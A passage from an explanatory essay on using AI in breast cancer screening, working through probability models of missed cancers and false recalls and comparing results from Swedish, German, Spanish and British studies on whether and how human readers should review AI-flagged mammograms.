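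Even these estimates of the gains are optimistic, because some cancers within each class are harder than others and both readers look at the same film with the same marks. False marks beside a tumour could lead both readers to dismiss the correct mark. If the second reader always dismissed what the first dismissed, the second reading would add nothing.

Recalling everyone whom either reader picks out also produces too many false recalls, so screening programmes usually have someone settle the doubtful cases. Let b be the probability that both initial readers miss the cancer, and a the share of the remaining cancers that the programme later dismisses. Then

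P(system failure) = b + a × (1 − b)

However good the initial readings become, failures cannot fall below *a*. Warren and colleagues reported results from replacing the second reader with an AI. The miss rates are high because they include cancers found later.

| First stage | b | a | Cancers missed in the end | Healthy women flagged at first | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two human readers | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.52 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
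| One reader and the AI | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The AI reduced b by nine percentage points, but a rose by eleven, and the final miss rates were almost the same. Arbitration still removed false recalls, which is its main purpose. Replacing the reader cut initial readings by 46%, allowing for cases the AI could not handle. Arbitrations rose by 53%, but total reading time fell by about 40% if an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

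### Reviewing only the disagreements

Every failure behind r is a disagreement, because the machine flags the cancer and the reader dismisses it. A clinic could therefore send only the disagreements to a second person, provided the machine doesn't flag most healthy women. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a share d of the disputed cancers, the system fails with probability

d × r × (1 − m) + d × (1 − q) × m + q × m

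The first term covers cancers that only the machine found, the second those that only the reader found, and the third those that both missed, which nobody reviews. With m = 0.10, r = 0.14 and q = 0.50, a reviewer who dismisses 40% of the disputed cancers lowers the failure probability from 0.176 to 0.120. With a perfect machine, the same reviewer would lower it from 0.14 to 0.056.

But the disputed cancers are the difficult ones. The arbitrators in the British study dismissed 76% of the later cancers that the AI had flagged. With d = 0.76, the failure probability in the example rises to 0.184, which is worse than with no review, because the reviewer also dismisses cancers that the reader had found without the machine. Review lowers the failure probability only if d is below about 0.72. If the reviewer can add recalls but never cancel them, the second term disappears and the failure probability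 is 0.146, though false recalls increase.

A different test may help more than another reading of the same mammogram. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on women whose mammograms looked normal but whom an AI rated as high-risk. Among those who also had an MRI scan, the rate of "early detection failure" was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. An MRI scan can reveal a tumour that was too faint on the mammogram for any reader to judge.

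### Should the reader decide at all?

For any one type of failure, a reader improves on the machine alone only if rescues, m × (1 − q), outnumber spoiled correct outputs, r × (1 − m). In the two-class field example, the machine alone would miss 104 of every 1,000 cancers. Readers rescue about 56 of these but spoil about 141 that the machine caught, so the machine with a reader misses 189.

The clinic should not dismiss its readers on the basis of this test, since a useless machine that marks nearly every film also does well on it. Suppose this machine marks 90% of healthy women, and readers recall 4% of all healthy women. Among 1,000 screened women, seven of whom have cancer, the reader causes about 0.6 more missed cancers and prevents about 854 false recalls. Removing the reader makes sense only if one missed cancer is at least as bad as about 1,400 false recalls.

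*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compares Google's AI with the first human reader on 115,973 British mammograms. Of all the cancers, including those that came to light later, the AI flagged 54.1% and the reader 43.7%. The AI also flagged 5.7% of healthy women, while the reader flagged 4.8%. That is about five extra false alarms for each extra cancer, before arbitration. The AI's advantage may be smaller than it looks, because Warren and colleagues found that, among the cancers that came to light later, the same version marked the wrong place in about half of those it flagged.

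### When a combination can beat both

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. The teams outperformed both in only 30% of cases.

A rule that chooses between a person's answer and a machine's answer must fail whenever both are wrong. Let u be the person's failure rate when working alone, and ρ the correlation between the two parties' failures. Guo and colleagues use the standard formula

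P(both fail) = u × m + ρ × √(u × (1 − u) × m × (1 − m))

If u = 0.20 and m = 0.10, this is 0.02 + 0.12 × ρ. With independent errors, a rule that always chose the correct answer when either the person or the machine had it would fail on only 2% of cases. At ρ = 0.5 it would fail on 8%. At ρ = 0.67 it would fail on 10%, because the person then makes every mistake the machine makes, and no choice between their answers can beat the machine.

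Low correlation between errors is not enough, because the rule must also select the right answer when the person and the machine disagree. With independent errors, they disagree on 26% of cases, and the machine is right in 69% of those, so overruling it at random would add errors. Overruling it helps only when the person is more likely to be right, and the usual guide to that is how confident each of them is.

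Guo and colleagues argue that above some threshold of correlation, no rule based on both parties' answers and confidence levels can beat the better party alone. Their simple formula for the threshold works only when both parties are right about half the time. For two parties who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation cannot exceed 1, so the formula cannot supply a cut-off for a screening clinic.

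The general pattern appears in their data, which pair people with AI models on image classification. Combining the answers gained 4.2 percentage points over the better party below the estimated threshold, but only 0.3 points above it, a gain that could be due to chance. Gains were also larger when one party's confidence was a much better guide to its correctness than the other's. These results don't cover discussions in which a person and an AI arrive at an answer that neither had at first.

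Jain and colleagues used such a rule in a fact-checking study. Their AI was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, nobody could overturn a correct AI verdict, so r no longer affected accuracy there.

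### What happened when screening programmes changed the readers' role

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women and used an AI to select films for a second radiologist. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, where two radiologists read every film. Recalls were only slightly higher in the AI group, at 1,110 compared with 1,027 in the control group.

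Screening can find more cancers without missing fewer, so the better test is the rate of interval cancers, which surface between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The AI group's rate met the trial's standard for being no worse, but the difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval for the ratio 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of healthy women not recalled, was 98.5% in both groups.

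The rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Screening therefore found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, although 53 of the 76 were invasive. The rise in sensitivity therefore overstates how many dangerous misses the new procedure prevented. The trial is still good evidence that most films don't need a second reader when an AI selects the ones that do.

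In the German study, two radiologists still read every examination, and one or both could use the AI. The study covered 461,818 women but did not randomise them. Radiologists chose whether to use the software for each examination, and some preferred to use it for those it had labelled normal. The researchers adjusted for this statistically. Interval cancers were not yet known when they published.

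A Spanish study went further and let the AI clear low-risk films with no human reading, while two radiologists with AI support read the remaining third. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes how Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues compared this with ordinary double reading in 31,301 women. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, but recalls rose too much to meet the study's standard for being no worse than double reading.

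| Study | Human readers in the AI group | Cancers found per 1,000, AI v standard | Recalls per 1,000, AI v standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | One for most women, two for the highest risk | 6.4 v 5.0 | 20.9 v 19.4 |
| Germany | Two | 6.7 v 5.7 | 37.4 v 38.3 |
| Spain | None for low risk, two for the rest | 7.3 v 6.3 | 55 v 48 |

Giving radiologists fewer films to read cannot by itself find a cancer, so the extra detections in Spain must have come from how they read the remaining films, with the AI's help.

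In the German data, radiologists added little on the films the AI classified as normal. They recalled 1,905 women from 154,891 such examinations in the AI group and found 20 cancers, about one for every 95 recalls. In a simulation where the AI cleared all these films alone, the programme still found 16.7% more cancers than the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. The simulation could not show how radiologists would behave if they saw only the more suspicious films.

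These results are better than average. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis covering more than a million examinations, found almost the same detection rate with AI as with conventional double reading (ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07). Using the AI to sort the films reduced recalls by 11% on average. Where the AI was an independent reader, the change in recalls ranged from a fall of 20% to a rise of 90%, depending partly on how the programme settled disagreements. A British trial with 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing an AI as the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

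### Keeping a person despite more errors

One reason to keep a human reader is that some cases may be unlike those used to train the machine. Only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's AI came from Siemens X-ray machines, which make up 16% of those in the British programme. In Warren and colleagues' study, screening with the AI found fewer of the cancers on Siemens images than two human readers did, although there were only 35 such cancers. Warren and colleagues also report that an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI's performance. When 12 British sites ran Google's AI on current examinations, the images differed enough from the earlier data that the AI's threshold had to be reset. The AI also could not process examinations from 8.7% of the women in Warren and colleagues' sample, including those with breast implants.

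This protection adds errors on ordinary cases. Suppose a machine normally misses 5% of cancers, with r = 0.08 and q = 0.50. Adding a reader raises the miss rate to 10.1%. On images from an unfamiliar X-ray machine, it misses 60%, and a reader lowers that to 33.2%. Having a reader on every case therefore reduces total misses only if at least 16% of the cancers are on unfamiliar images. If the clinic can tell which images those are, it does better to send only those to readers. A change that nobody has noticed is harder to handle, but regular human reading of a random sample could reveal it without exposing every patient to the reader's errors.

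Accountability is a separate argument. A patient whose cancer was missed can ask a human reader to explain the decision, and a professional body can investigate. Elías-Cabot and colleagues call for research on the legal and safety questions of excluding films from human reading, and say that patients' trust is at stake. But a radiologist who spent 16 seconds on a film labelled normal may have little to explain. The clinic that chose the threshold and the software supplier could also be answerable, perhaps for more of what went wrong.

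The case against keeping the human reader is that readers' errors harm patients. In *AI Reads First* (2026), a reply to two radiologists who wanted AI to handle paperwork and leave the images to people, the physician Robin Blackstone writes, "paperwork never missed a cancer. The reading did." Readers are also scarce. Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to Warren and colleagues, so reading films that an AI could safely clear takes time from other patients. This argument is strongest for the films with the lowest risk scores and weaker for the ones the AI flags, where the British arbitrators prevented about 25 false recalls for every cancer they dismissed.
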